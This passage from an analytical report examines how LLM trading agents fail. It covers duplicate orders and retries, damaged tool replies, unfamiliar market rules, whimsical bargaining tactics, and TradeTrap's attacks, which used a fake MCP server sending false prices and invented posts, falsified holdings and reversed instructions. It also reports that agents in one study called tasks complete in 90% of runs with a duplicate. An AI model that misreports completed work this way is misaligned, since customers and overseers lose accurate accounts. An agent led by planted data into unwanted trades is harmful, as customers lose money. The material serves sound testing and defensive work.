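| Retry with the same enforced identifier | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Retry with a new identifier | 100 | 200 | 200 |
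| Check once, and retry if the order isn't listed | 100 | 200 | 100, or 200 if the list is out of date |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Some brokers' identifiers don't offer this protection. tastytrade's is only a label that helps a customer recognize an order, and repeating it doesn't stop a second purchase. Binance lets a customer reuse an identifier once the earlier order has filled or expired, according to its *trading requests* page. A market order usually fills at once, so the exchange could accept the retry as a new order. The forum thread includes a complaint about such duplicates. Alpaca's *Placing Orders* explains how to look up an order by its identifier, which makes checking easier, but the lookup can't find an order that hasn't arrived.

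tastytrade has a further safeguard for agents that connect through MCP. Each order needs a single-use token from a trial run of the same order, so repeating the call fails. An agent that also repeated the trial run would presumably get a new token, however, and could still buy twice.

### How well models avoid duplicates

Li tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs, using simulated services for jobs such as charging customers and publishing posts. Li instructed the models to perform each action exactly once. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, weaker models repeated the action in 18% of runs. The strongest models repeated it in 0.5%, because they first checked whether it had gone through. When the request was still on its way, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

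Once every service accepted identifiers, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicate cases, the agent had left the identifier off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a customer who relied on a trading agent's summary might not learn of a second purchase.

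Automatic retries by the harness reduced the share of runs in which every action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. In AgentCheck, automatic retries had solved the weakest model's problems with timeouts, but Li points out that earlier tests of this kind didn't track whether an action that appeared to fail had actually taken effect. A harness can safely retry price requests automatically, but it needs a separate procedure for orders.

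Models can also pick the wrong identifier when retrying. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models a valid identifier and, in most versions of the prompt, an invalid one as well. Sol and Terra always retried with the valid one. Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna used the invalid identifier 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. The models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made the error more likely. The harness can prevent this error by storing and attaching the identifier itself.

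### Where tool calls go wrong

ToolRobustBench, the test by Zheng and colleagues, separates mistakes in making a tool call from mistakes in reading the result. It has 15,456 cases, covering seven models and 14 subtypes of fault. The models, which include Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, used 16 simple tools for jobs such as checking air quality and creating a support ticket. Without faults, they succeeded 97.9% of the time. Their success then depended heavily on where the fault entered:

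| Location of the fault | Examples | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's name or description | An obscure name, or two tools that look alike | 91.8% |
| User's request | Vague or contradictory wording | 77.3% |
| Running the tool | A timeout, or attempts with conflicting results | 68.8% |
| Returned data | Renamed or missing fields, wrong values, competing results | 45.5% |

Every model did worst when the tool's reply was damaged, and even the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only 56.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues traced each failure to its earliest mistake. With altered requests, about 90% of failures began when the model chose the wrong tool. With damaged replies, the model had usually called the tool correctly, and 92% of failures began when it took a wrong value from the reply.

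Damaged replies are difficult to use because the model has to work out which parts it can still trust. The success rate was 46.0% when fields had new names or positions, and 14.2% when some of the evidence was missing. The second figure is low partly because some replies were so heavily damaged that even a human reader often couldn't use them. But the reader could recover at least part of the answer from all 20 lightly damaged replies in the sample, while no model solved more than half of the lightly damaged cases in the test.

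After a fault in running the tool, the models correctly judged whether a retry made sense 94.9% of the time, but identified the right final result only 73.8% of the time. The first figure is weak evidence of how they would handle trading orders, because the tools had no lasting effects, so repeating a call did no harm. The loss of about 30 points after a failed first call in AgentRobustBench was also measured on tasks without real orders.

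Combining two faults usually lowered success rates further. Zheng and colleagues tested five pairs, and at the heaviest setting the average success rate was 20.0%, compared with 29.2% for the harder fault of each pair alone. The largest additional drops came when competing results in the reply were combined with either similar tools or a contradictory request. A trading agent could face the first combination if it chose between two similar quote tools and then received a reply listing both a last price and a closing price.

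Some pairs of faults did less harm than the harder fault alone. At the heaviest setting, scores were 11 points higher with both an abstract tool description and a distracting request than with the harder of the two alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that scores may already have been too low to fall much further, or that the combined faults were easier to notice, and they don't treat this as real robustness. Adding plain alternative names beside obscure ones in the tools had a clearer benefit, raising GPT-5.4-mini's success from 21 out of 30 to 30 out of 30.

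### Faults that code caught

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account with live prices. Ordinary code watches the market and carries out trading rules, while Claude models talk to the operator and review the rules each night. Zhang and Li's catalogue of 20 entries covers 13 defects that reviewers found before the software went into use, one design decision, and six faults that appeared in operation. Code caught three of those six faults, and the operator found the other three.

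In one case, the price feed sent a previous close that wasn't a finite number, and AllPath's code rejected it on arrival. A common example of such a value is NaN ("not a number"), which makes almost any comparison false. If the code had accepted a NaN, a rule to sell after a 5% fall from the previous close would never have triggered, and no error would have appeared.

In one case, the software couldn't read the format of a model's analysis, so it passed the decision to the operator instead of guessing what the model meant.

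The third fault did more damage. A program that AllPath needed to trade options (contracts whose value depends on a stock's price) disappeared from the computer. The agent had already sold the stock in a position that also included options, but its attempts to close the options failed for two and a half hours, with 18 errors logged before the orders succeeded. Zhang and Li credit the code with containing the fault, but the options stayed open all that time. Retrying couldn't help while the program was missing, so they recommend checking for such programs in advance and sending a separate alert when one is missing.

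### Faults that a person or the agent found later

AllPath's agent tried to trade options while the market was closed. The broker sent back code 200, which means success, but no order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. These nonexistent trades used up five one-time rules, which trigger once and then stay off until the operator resets them.

The agent treated a failed trade as complete, which is the opposite of the mistake that leads to duplicate orders. If the rule was a stop-loss, the position would then have been unprotected. None of AllPath's automatic checks detected the error, and the operator found it by reading the trading journal. The software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

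The operator also found that all four live strategies had been in draft status for days. AllPath monitors only active strategies, so their stop-losses were off, although every page displayed them normally. The remaining operational fault was an email password pasted with an invisible non-breaking space, which retries could not have fixed.

Records can also mislead the person checking them. One page showed an order's submission time, 16:27 on a Monday, as its fill time. The order filled at 9:34 the next morning, and the operator misunderstood the position for 17 hours.

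The agent itself found a fault in its limits on Nvidia shares. The rules allowed further purchases while the position's weight was below 12, intended as 12%, but the software measured weights as decimals, so 12 meant 1,200% of the account and the limit could never take effect. The code had accepted the rule because 12 is a valid number. During a nightly review, the agent noticed that the strategy's target weight was 0.2 and proposed decimal limits, which the operator approved.

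### Thirteen days without stop-losses

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* that a settings change switched off the stop-losses and profit targets of four trading agents from August 13 to 25. The agents normally choose the stops and targets, and separate software carries them out. Hygentra, the company that develops and runs the agents, was moving its software to new infrastructure at the time. It had begun placing some real orders on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid in July.

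Bitcoin rose 7.1% on one day in the period and 7.3% on another, two of its three largest daily moves in the six-month study. The most active agent traded throughout the study despite the missing stops. Reconciliation jobs, which bring the company's records into line with the exchange's, closed 30 positions in place of the usual stops and targets.

By luck, these trades improved the results, so a customer looking only at profits would have seen no sign of a problem. Without the trades, the breakout agent's summed returns fall from a gain of 9.9 percentage points to a loss of 4.7, and the trend-following agent's fall from a gain of 37.0 points to 29.6.

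When the software resumed, it recorded old stops at their declared levels. The log may therefore make some exits look more orderly than they were, and Naja and colleagues use it to measure how well the stops worked. The company intended the change of settings, but nothing in the system blocked new trades while the stops were off. A harness can regularly test whether it can still carry out a stop, and refuse new positions if the test fails. Stop orders held at the exchange would have remained active.

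### Research failures in a trading swarm

The widest outage simultaneously affected 190 of the 200 agents in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each agent traded a $100,000 paper account from October 1 to 9. The agents ran on Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and most worked in groups whose members could read each other's messages or notes.

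On the first day, 91 scheduled or requested sessions failed before the model started because the messages and notes from other agents, though valid, exceeded an obsolete size limit in the software. The harness tried each session three times, but retrying couldn't help because the text was still too long. The team fixed the limit after the market closed. Agents working alone had no such messages and lost no sessions, so the fault weakened the study's comparison between isolated and communicating groups.

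On the last day, 1,633 research calls failed: 863 web searches, 499 requests for stock market data, 139 for economic data and 132 for company filings. Nearly all the errors came from OpenAI's service. The agents' main models came from four families, but all the agents sent their research to the same smaller set of models, so using a different main model did not protect an agent from the failures.

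The software registered the failures, but each agent decided whether it still had enough information to trade, and some traded on weaker evidence. The software hadn't saved the provider's error messages, so Fayaz and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the failures or whether the right response was to wait, fix a login or switch providers.

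## Unfamiliar assets, events and rules

When an exchange halts trading in a stock, the price stops moving and the broker rejects new orders. The data is correct and nothing has failed, but a trading agent could easily mistake the halt for an outage. It has to know what a halt is to respond properly. Direct evidence on such cases is limited, consisting mainly of one well-documented episode among trading agents and some tests with hidden company names. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from language models working on other tasks.

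### Broken inputs and unfamiliar ones

A broken input is wrong, so the agent should discard it and look for the correct value. An unfamiliar input is right, so the agent should keep it and find out what it means. The two can look identical when they arrive:

| What the agent sees | If the input is broken | If it is valid but new | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticker missing from the harness's list | A typo | A company that listed this morning | The exchange's list of securities |
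| A price that halves overnight | A feed error | A two-for-one stock split | Notices of stock splits |
| A frozen price and rejected orders | A failed feed or server | A trading halt | The exchange's halt notices |
| A crash in a token that is about to close | A wrong price | A payout to holders that the price doesn't reflect | The market's own rules |
| An extra field called "adj_factor" | A garbled reply | A field the broker has just added | The broker's documentation |

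Suppose an agent holds 100 shares of Norwell Pumps, bought at $50, with instructions to sell if the price falls to $45. After a two-for-one split, it holds 200 shares at $25, still worth $5,000. If the price feed updates before the account record does, the agent sees 100 shares at $25, mistakes the split for a 50% loss, and sells. It gets a fair price, but it has sold half of the customer's position even though the position had not lost value.

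A price-band check makes this case worse, because it rejects the correct price of $25 as too far from $50. If the check compares each new price with the last one it accepted, it will keep rejecting correct prices until someone resets it.

Stock splits and trading halts have standard definitions, and exchanges announce them, so ordinary code can adjust the records before the model sees them. An unusual payout rule is harder to handle because the model itself has to read the rule and apply it.

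### Why a model falls back on the nearest familiar case

Language models learn from text, and they tend to default to the response that fits most similar situations. *BrainBench* (2026), a test made of brainteasers, includes questions about short trips to places such as a car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but a car wash requires bringing the car. Models averaged 40% on questions with this kind of unstated physical constraint. They know that a car wash needs a car but often fail to use that knowledge. A trading agent that sees a crash may similarly default to cutting losses, since most writing about crashes concerns doing so.

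Agents can also assume a familiar rule where it doesn't apply. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trading platform from the team behind DX Terminal Pro. Most of its accounts held simulated money, and the simulator left out funding payments between traders. Some agents reported funding income anyway, probably because they assumed the simulated contracts paid funding as real contracts of this type do.

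In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced Chinese stock codes with labels such as "asset_0017" and gave the model Step-3.5-Flash only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. The model justified buying asset_0017 partly on the grounds that "fundamental support remains strong", although it had no information about the company's business.

Putting the new rule in the prompt helps, but models don't reliably use it. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,899 tasks that depended on new material in the prompt, such as the laws of a fictional country or a newly created financial instrument. On average, the models solved 17.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, solved 23.7%. Each task was graded on about 17 criteria, so a failed task doesn't mean the model learned nothing.

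Ignoring the supplied material was a leading cause of failure. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), a later analysis of the same test, traced 95.5% of the required items to the task or its accompanying material, and most of those were stated explicitly. Twelve methods meant to help models learn from the material did little better than giving them all of it. A firm that pastes an exchange's rulebook into the prompt therefore still has to test whether the agent applies it.

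### The elimination rule in DX Terminal Pro

The clearest trading example comes from DX Terminal Pro, the live memecoin market. From the seventh day, the market removed its least valuable token at regular intervals, until only one was left, according to a press release from DXRG (2026), the company that ran it. Each elimination had three steps:

1. The market selected the token with the lowest total value.
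2. It used the money in that token's trading pool to buy the leading token.
3. Holders of the eliminated token received compensation from a reserve, in proportion to their holdings.

A holder who expects an elimination has to compare the payout with the proceeds of a sale. Ignoring later price changes, selling is better only if:

s × (1 − 0.023) > f × R

Here s is the current market value of the holding, 0.023 is the 2.3% trading fee, f is the holder's share of all the tokens eligible for compensation, and R is the value of the reserve. Suppose an agent holds 1% of the eligible tokens and the reserve is worth 10 ETH (ether), so the agent is due 0.1 ETH. If a crash has cut the market value of its holding to 0.04 ETH, selling would bring in about 0.039 ETH instead, less than half as much. With the same price chart but a reserve of only 3 ETH, the payout would be 0.03 ETH and selling would be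 right.

In tests before the launch, a token called DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination, although its holders were due compensation. Agents sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours. They took the falling price as proof that their reason for owning the token no longer held, which would have been reasonable in most markets. Barton and colleagues traced this error to the prompt, which gave the crash more prominence than the compensation.

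The team rewrote this part of the prompt to explain the payout before the crash. The new text was almost a direct copy of the rule in the project's whitepaper, and appeared alongside the agent's holdings and the state of the market. The team sensibly didn't tell agents to hold, because an instruction to hold through every elimination would be wrong whenever the payout was too small.

Barton and colleagues changed the prompt to correct a misreading they already knew about, and the share of capital that agents in the affected test group had invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. They describe this as the largest single improvement of the pre-launch tests. It doesn't prove that the agents became better at handling unfamiliar rules in general, because the team corrected only one misreading and used only one model, Qwen3-235B.

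The amount invested is also an indirect measure of understanding, because an agent that bought every token on offer would raise it too. A stronger test would repeat the elimination with a large payout and a small one, and check that agents held in the first case and sold in the second. Investing more also does not mean earning more. In the live market, which used the corrected prompt, only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit.

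Later work by the same team suggests a limit to what prompts can fix. On the second platform, the team asked agents to work out how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed their position. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but their position sizes didn't change. Better wording is less likely to fix this than the DOGPANTS problem, where the prompt had obscured a fact that the agents needed, because here the agents had already worked out the relevant number.

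### Strange bargaining tactics

Unfamiliar arguments can also lead an agent to accept a bad price. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft Research study by Huang, Payne and colleagues, tested this in a simulated market for coffee beans. One agent had ten beans to sell and valued each at $4. The other had $30 to spend and valued each bean at $8. Over five turns, they could make offers, counter them, accept or walk away. Any price between $4 and $8 left both better off.

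The researchers had a language model turn each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 12 bargaining tactics, roughly 30,000 in total. One buyer, based on an article about the mathematics of neural networks, claimed that a "vanishing gradient problem" prevented its wallet from paying more than $3 a bean. Another cited an imaginary treaty that capped the price at $2.

A seller that lets all ten beans go for $3 each receives $30 for goods it values at $40. To avoid the loss, it only has to notice that three is less than four. GPT-5 played the buyer against three different sellers:

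| Seller | Share of negotiations in which it sold at a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model | 17.1% |

Without the tactics, GPT-5 negotiated with itself 1,000 times and neither side ever made a loss. If its normal loss rate as a seller were 0.5%, a run with no seller losses would happen less than 1% of the time, so the tactics probably caused the losses. All three models are older than those in use in December 2026.

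Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training prepares models for tricks that work on people, but not for ones that almost nobody would fall for. They observed that sellers resisted well-known tactics, such as opening with an extreme offer. But they give no loss rate for those tactics, and many of the strange messages also contained invented facts. The results therefore don't show how much of the harm came from the messages' strangeness rather than their false claims.

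The percentages don't carry over to ordinary trading, because when an agent trades shares on an exchange, its order joins a queue and the agent doesn't negotiate the price. The study is more relevant to agents that negotiate private deals or read odd stories in a token's description.

The simplest defence carries over better, because a seller's lowest acceptable price is a number and ordinary code can reject any sale below it, however inventive the argument. A tester could also use the method of generating tactics with articles about obscure financial history, to produce events that no one on the team would have thought of.

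### Trading unfamiliar assets and markets

An unfamiliar name seems to do little harm when the agent has useful data about the asset. Zhu and colleagues tested Step-3.5-Flash on 300 large Chinese stocks, with three different amounts of information. They ran each version with real stock codes and dates, then with both hidden:

| What the model received | Median return, real names and dates | Median return, hidden |
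|---|---|---|
| Stock codes and its own account only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A table of price-based indicators | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Tools for looking up prices and indicators | −2.11% | −1.83% |

When the model had only meaningless labels for the stocks, it kept its money in cash, which was the right response. With real stock codes and no other market data, it traded on memorized information about the companies and lost a little. Once it had price data, hiding the names barely changed its returns, although it gave different reasons for its trades. The test covers one model, and the stocks with hidden names still followed the ordinary rules of the Chinese market.

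Moving to a different kind of market may be harder. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents live for 50 days in stocks and in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Agents that did well in one market didn't reliably do well in the other.

Agents may also fail to adjust when a familiar market becomes unusually volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions on the second platform into six groups by how much the asset's price had been moving. Prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest, but the median leverage (the size of a position relative to the money backing it) was 5 in every group. The system forcibly closed 0.7% of positions in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

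The agents' leverage mostly followed a risk setting that customers had chosen, so the agents may have detected the volatility even though neither the model nor the harness reduced leverage when conditions changed. A tester can look for this kind of weakness in a backtest by choosing periods with very different markets. Zhu and colleagues used ten periods of about 43 trading days each, ranging from a 6.5% fall to a 24.3% rise.

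### How to make an input new to a model

AI developers rarely publish their training data, so a tester can't look up whether a model has already seen a particular event. One solution is to hide the names. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) does this by numbering companies and tickers in order of first appearance.

Labels alone are not enough for an agent with tools, because a price lookup could return the real name. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the harness converts each label to the real code before it queries the data, then hides the code again in the reply. The labels stay the same within a run and change between runs.

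The tester should then check whether the disguise works. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the stock and date behind 200 disguised sets of price data. The best model's first guess was the right stock only 3% of the time. News is harder to disguise. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, cites research in which models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues. Wang therefore also masked people and products and rescaled the prices. A scan of 4,830 prompts found no remaining names or dates, although a model may still recognize a famous crash.

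A second method uses events that happened after the model's training cutoff, so the outcomes can't be in its training data. When Wang's Gemini-based agent was given the companies' names, it earned 0.33% per earnings announcement before its cutoff and lost 0.26% after it. The survey reports that the Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) of the agents in *Profit Mirage* also fell after the cutoff, by 51% to 62%.

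Recent events are scarce, however. Wang had only 75 earnings announcements from after every model's cutoff, so an agent would have had to predict more than 62.7% of them correctly to be statistically distinguishable from guessing. These events are also new only in their outcomes. An earnings report from August 2026 is the same kind of event as one from 2020, so an agent that handles it well may still misunderstand an elimination rule.

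To test an agent on a new rule, the tester has to invent one, alter a real one, or find one so obscure or recent that the model is unlikely to know it. Dou and colleagues used all three. To check that the material was new to the model they tested, they removed it from the prompt, and the model then solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

The same approach works for trading. Suppose an agent holds 100 Norwell shares, and the price has fallen from $50 to $41. A notice describes an invented rule under which the company will buy back every share held at Friday's close for a fixed sum on Monday. The tester runs three versions:

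| Sum in the notice | Selling now brings | Holding brings | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $47 a share | $4,100 | $4,700 | Hold |
| $35 a share | $4,100 | $3,500 | Sell |
| Left out | $4,100 | Unknown | Look up the sum, or report that it is missing |

An agent that responds to every crash the same way gets only one version right, the second if it always sells and the first if its prompt tells it to always hold.

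A careful agent might suspect that the notice in the $47 version is false, because in a real market other traders would quickly push the price close to $47. The tester can address this with a second tool that confirms the notice. The tester can also change the amounts and wording between runs and keep the scenarios private, because a published rule may end up in the next model's training data.

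## False prices and false account records

A false account record can cause a series of bad orders, because the agent reads it before each new order, while a false price can cause just one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* lists only two studies that test an agent's books and records, and finds none that compares an agent's record with the broker's while a fault is present. One of the two, TradeTrap, supplies nearly all the controlled evidence below.

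### Returns under four faults

In the October 2025 backtests described earlier, Yan and colleagues gave each agent $5,000 and introduced one fault at a time. Their procedural agent was ValueCell, and they name AI-Trader as their example of the adaptive design. The returns for the month were:

| Fault | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, with fault | Procedural, clean | Procedural, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
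| Fake news | 11.59% | 5.26% | Not reported | 5.83% |
| Reversed instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Fake trades in the history | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| False current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

Each of the first three faults lowered the adaptive agent's return by about 6 to 7 percentage points. False holdings, by contrast, raised one agent's return and nearly ruined the other agent. The study also tested a false price feed, for which it gives the agent's logs but no monthly return.

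### A 60% fall that never happened

A fake MCP server behaved normally until October 22, then sent the adaptive agent false prices showing a crash, along with invented X and Reddit posts to match. An agent that checked the crash against social media would have found support for it. A second source helps only if its data doesn't pass through the same server.

| Date | Prices shown | What the agent did | Cash in its log |
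|---|---|---|---|
| October 22 | Microsoft $200, Apple $100 | Bought 5 Microsoft shares and 9 Apple shares | $739.00 |
| October 23 | Microsoft $520.54, Apple $258.45 | Sold all 14 shares | $5,667.75 |
| October 24 | Little changed | Made no trade, and listed 9 Apple shares as a current holding | $3,352.95 |

In its summary for October 22, the agent expressed no doubt about the prices. It tried to buy 31 Nvidia shares at an apparent price of $50 each, and only a lack of cash stopped it. Yan and colleagues report that the agent spent 78% of its cash, but the log shows purchases of $1,900 out of $2,639, or 72%. They don't explain why only $2,639 of the original $5,000 was left before these purchases.

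By its own figures, the agent made $3,028.75 overnight, but this profit depended on the simulator filling its orders at the false prices. The reported falls of 61% and 60% imply that the shares had been trading at about $513 and $250, so the 14 shares would have cost about $4,800 at those prices. A real broker would have rejected at least part of the purchase, and an agent with more cash would have bought a position about two and a half times as large as it intended.

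On October 24, the agent still counted the nine Apple shares it had sold the day before, valuing them at $2,336.22. Its total for cash and shares was $5,689, almost the same as the previous day's $5,668, so checking the account's total value would not have revealed the error.

Yan and colleagues say the model hallucinated the shares. But their note on that day's input reads "Portfolio reconciliation indicates partial holding retention," so the agent may have been repeating a false record that the system gave it. The published logs don't show whether the error was a hallucination, which a better model might fix, or came from a false record, which a better model wouldn't fix.

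### How a false holding feeds itself

Suppose an agent wants to own h* shares of a stock. It reads its record, which shows r shares, and orders the difference. Its true holding h then changes as follows:

h(t+1) = h(t) + (h* − r(t))

If the record is correct, r(t) equals h(t). One order brings the holding to h*, and the next order is zero. If the record is stuck at some value r, the agent places the same order every day, and after n days it holds:

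h(n) = h(0) + n(h* − r)

Each order is correct given the record the agent receives. But the record doesn't change when the order is filled, so nothing in the agent's input shows that it has already traded enough.

Suppose an agent wants 100 shares of Norwell Pumps and already holds them, along with $15,000 in cash. The price is $50 on the first day and rises by $1 a day. If the account record is stuck at zero shares, the agent buys 100 shares on the first day and 100 on the second. On the third day it has $4,900 left, too little to buy another 100 shares for $5,200, so the buying stops. It now holds 300 shares instead of 100, and they make up 76% of the account. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that enforces this cash limit by rejecting any order that exceeds the available cash and making the agent decide again.

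Now suppose the record is stuck at 200 shares. The agent sells 100 a day to get back to its target, and the account allows short selling:

| Day | Price | True holding | Cash | True account value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $51 | −100 | $25,100 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $54 | −400 | $41,000 | $19,400 |
| 10 | $59 | −900 | $69,500 | $16,400 |
| 20 | $69 | −1,900 | $134,000 | $2,900 |

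The loss accelerates because the agent adds 100 borrowed shares every day. A $1 rise in the share price costs it $100 after the second day's sale and $1,900 after the twentieth. Each sale brings in cash, so a check on available cash never stops the loop, and the account appears to the agent to be gaining value. The fault could be detected from the recorded holding, which never changes after a sale, or from the cash balance, which is far too high. A real broker would demand collateral for the borrowed shares and would probably close the position well before day 20.

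### The loop in TradeTrap

Yan and colleagues produced both versions by altering the holdings that the agents read, while a separate file kept the true record. They told the adaptive agent that it owned none of the target stock. It kept buying, and its largest holding peaked at 63% of the portfolio, compared with 39% in the clean run.

The procedural agent was told that it always owned shares and was allowed to sell short. It kept selling as the market rose. Its account fell from $5,000 to $1,928.82, a loss of 61.4% (the results list 61.02%), while its reported cash balance went up. At its worst point, the account was down 92% from its peak. On average, the agent's positions were about 6.5 times the value of the account, compared with about a fifth in the clean run.

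The false record made the positions grow, but whether they made money depended on the direction of the market. If the market had fallen in October, the short seller would have made money and the repeated buyer would have lost it. The adaptive agent's 9.83% return therefore doesn't show that it coped well. It earned 2 percentage points more than in the clean run by taking more risk, with volatility rising from 13.7% to 20.1% and maximum drawdown from 2.3% to 3.1%.

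Even the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts returns for risk, can be misleading here. The procedural agent that lost 61% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.98, normally a good score. The ratio uses the average of daily percentage returns, so a partial rebound in a nearly empty account counts as an enormous gain. For example, an account that falls from $5,000 to $500 and then recovers to $2,000 has daily returns of −90% and +300%, an average of +105%.

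### Fake trades in the history

In another test, Yan and colleagues added fake trades to the files where the agents stored their positions. Each entry showed the agent selling what it held and buying something else, with realistic times, prices and identification numbers. The entries stayed in the file, so one fake trade could affect many later decisions.

An agent that owns Norwell but reads that it has sold the shares will stop watching them, and may try to manage a stock it never bought. The damage was less dramatic than with the stuck holdings. Neither agent built up an extreme position, and returns fell behind gradually, so a limit on position size would probably not have raised an alarm.

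The adaptive agent kept 59% of its money invested, compared with 75% in the clean run. If each invested dollar had earned as much as in the clean run, the lower investment alone would have cut the return from 7.81% to about 6.2%. The actual return was 1.88%, so most of the shortfall probably came from poorer stock choices or worse timing.

### Reversed instructions and fake news

Yan and colleagues also reversed the directional cues in the agents' prompts and left the market data unchanged. This attack raised the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391, and at one point the agent had almost all its money in a single stock. The procedural agent traded about as often as before.

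The adaptive agent's reported gain of 0.89% excludes trading costs. If its 391 trades averaged $500 each and lost 0.1% to fees and slippage, they would cost about $196, or 3.9% of the starting capital, and the gain would become a loss of about 3%.

For the fake-news test, the team invented market crises and technological breakthroughs while keeping the prices real. The adaptive agent has two clean runs for comparison, one without news and one with real news:

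| Adaptive agent | Return | Maximum drawdown | Largest holding at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 39% |
| Real news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 80% |
| Fake news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 77% |

The agent's return with fake news was less than half its return with real news, but only 2.6 points lower than with no news. Fake news didn't cause the agent to concentrate its money, because the agent had already done that with real news.

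The procedural agent earned 5.83% with fake news, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that its fixed stages partly protected it. They describe the result as close to the clean baseline, but they give no result for the procedural agent with real news, and the clean runs on their chart all belong to the adaptive agent. In the other tests, the procedural agent's clean return was 0.91% or 0.99%. Fake news is very unlikely to have raised its return sixfold, so the set-up probably differed in some other way. The 5.83% return is therefore poor evidence of whether the agent resisted the false stories.

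### Comparing the two designs

Yan and colleagues conclude that adaptive agents are more vulnerable to false information and procedural agents to false records. The reversed instructions offer some support for the claim about false information, since the adaptive agent lost 89% of its clean return and the procedural agent lost 37%. But the procedural agent had only about a fifth of its money invested, so its mistakes could cost it less.

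The second half rests mainly on the 61% loss, which comes from an unfair comparison. The adaptive agent's record was stuck at zero, which leads to buying, while the procedural agent's record was stuck above zero and it was allowed to sell short. A procedural agent with a record stuck at zero might also have made money that October. To compare the designs, a tester would have to give both agents both faults, with the same rules on short selling. Both agents were tested with one kind of false record, fake trades, and the adaptive agent lost more.

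Yan and colleagues also tested only a single month, and they don't name the language model behind the agents or report any repeat runs. In AI-Trader, Fan and colleagues ran six models on Nasdaq-100 stocks with clean inputs from October 1 to November 7, 2025, and the returns ranged from −0.06% to 9.56%. Changing the model can therefore affect returns as much as most of the faults in TradeTrap did. In STOCKBENCH, even the same agent's return varied by a few percentage points from run to run.

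A drop from 0.91% to 0.57% is no evidence of harm on that scale, and the drops of 6 to 7 points are suggestive at best. The 61% loss is more convincing because it doesn't depend on statistics and can be traced from the false record through the repeated sales.

### False records without an attacker

Ordinary software faults can also leave an agent with a false record. The trading agent that Zhang and Li run, for example, recorded trades that never existed. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, describes three more cases from an agent that manages cryptocurrency wallets:

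- The agent decided that a user had no account at the exchange Hyperliquid. It kept repeating this after the underlying problem had been fixed, instead of checking again.
- The agent reported that a transaction had failed when it had actually gone through. A retry after a false report of failure led to a second swap of 200 USDT, a token worth about a dollar.
- An exchange offered to cancel an order and replace it in one step. When it rejected the replacement, it still cancelled the original, so the user had no order in place.

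If the cancelled order in the last case were a stop-loss, the agent might keep treating the position as protected. Regularly comparing the agent's record with the broker's would expose all these errors, except perhaps the first, where the agent had to look up the account again and didn't.

### The transfer of a whole token balance

On February 22, 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to give about $300 in crypto tokens to a stranger on X. It instead sent its entire balance, about 52 million tokens. The bot had started a few days earlier with $50,000 and an instruction to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026).

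Finder gives the bot's own estimate of the loss, about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts it at $441,788. The recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000. The higher figures are paper values, because the transfer was about 5% of the token supply and selling that many at once would have lowered the price.

The best account of the cause comes from the bot's owner, Nik Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He describes this sequence:

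1. The bot's conversation came to include a tool name of more than 200 characters. The model provider rejected the whole conversation, and Pash had to start a new one.
2. The bot read its old messages and picked up its habit of buying tokens for people who asked for money. It didn't learn that it already owned about 52 million tokens, which the token's creator had given it.
3. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320. The bot bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and checked its balance only afterwards.
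4. It took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

The balance was correct. The bot lacked the earlier balance, which it needed to work out how much it had just bought:

tokens bought = balance after − balance before

The agent mistakenly treated the earlier balance as zero, much like the TradeTrap agent that always read its holding as zero. Its software had a safeguard that saved important facts to a file before shortening a long conversation, but a crash caused it to skip that step.

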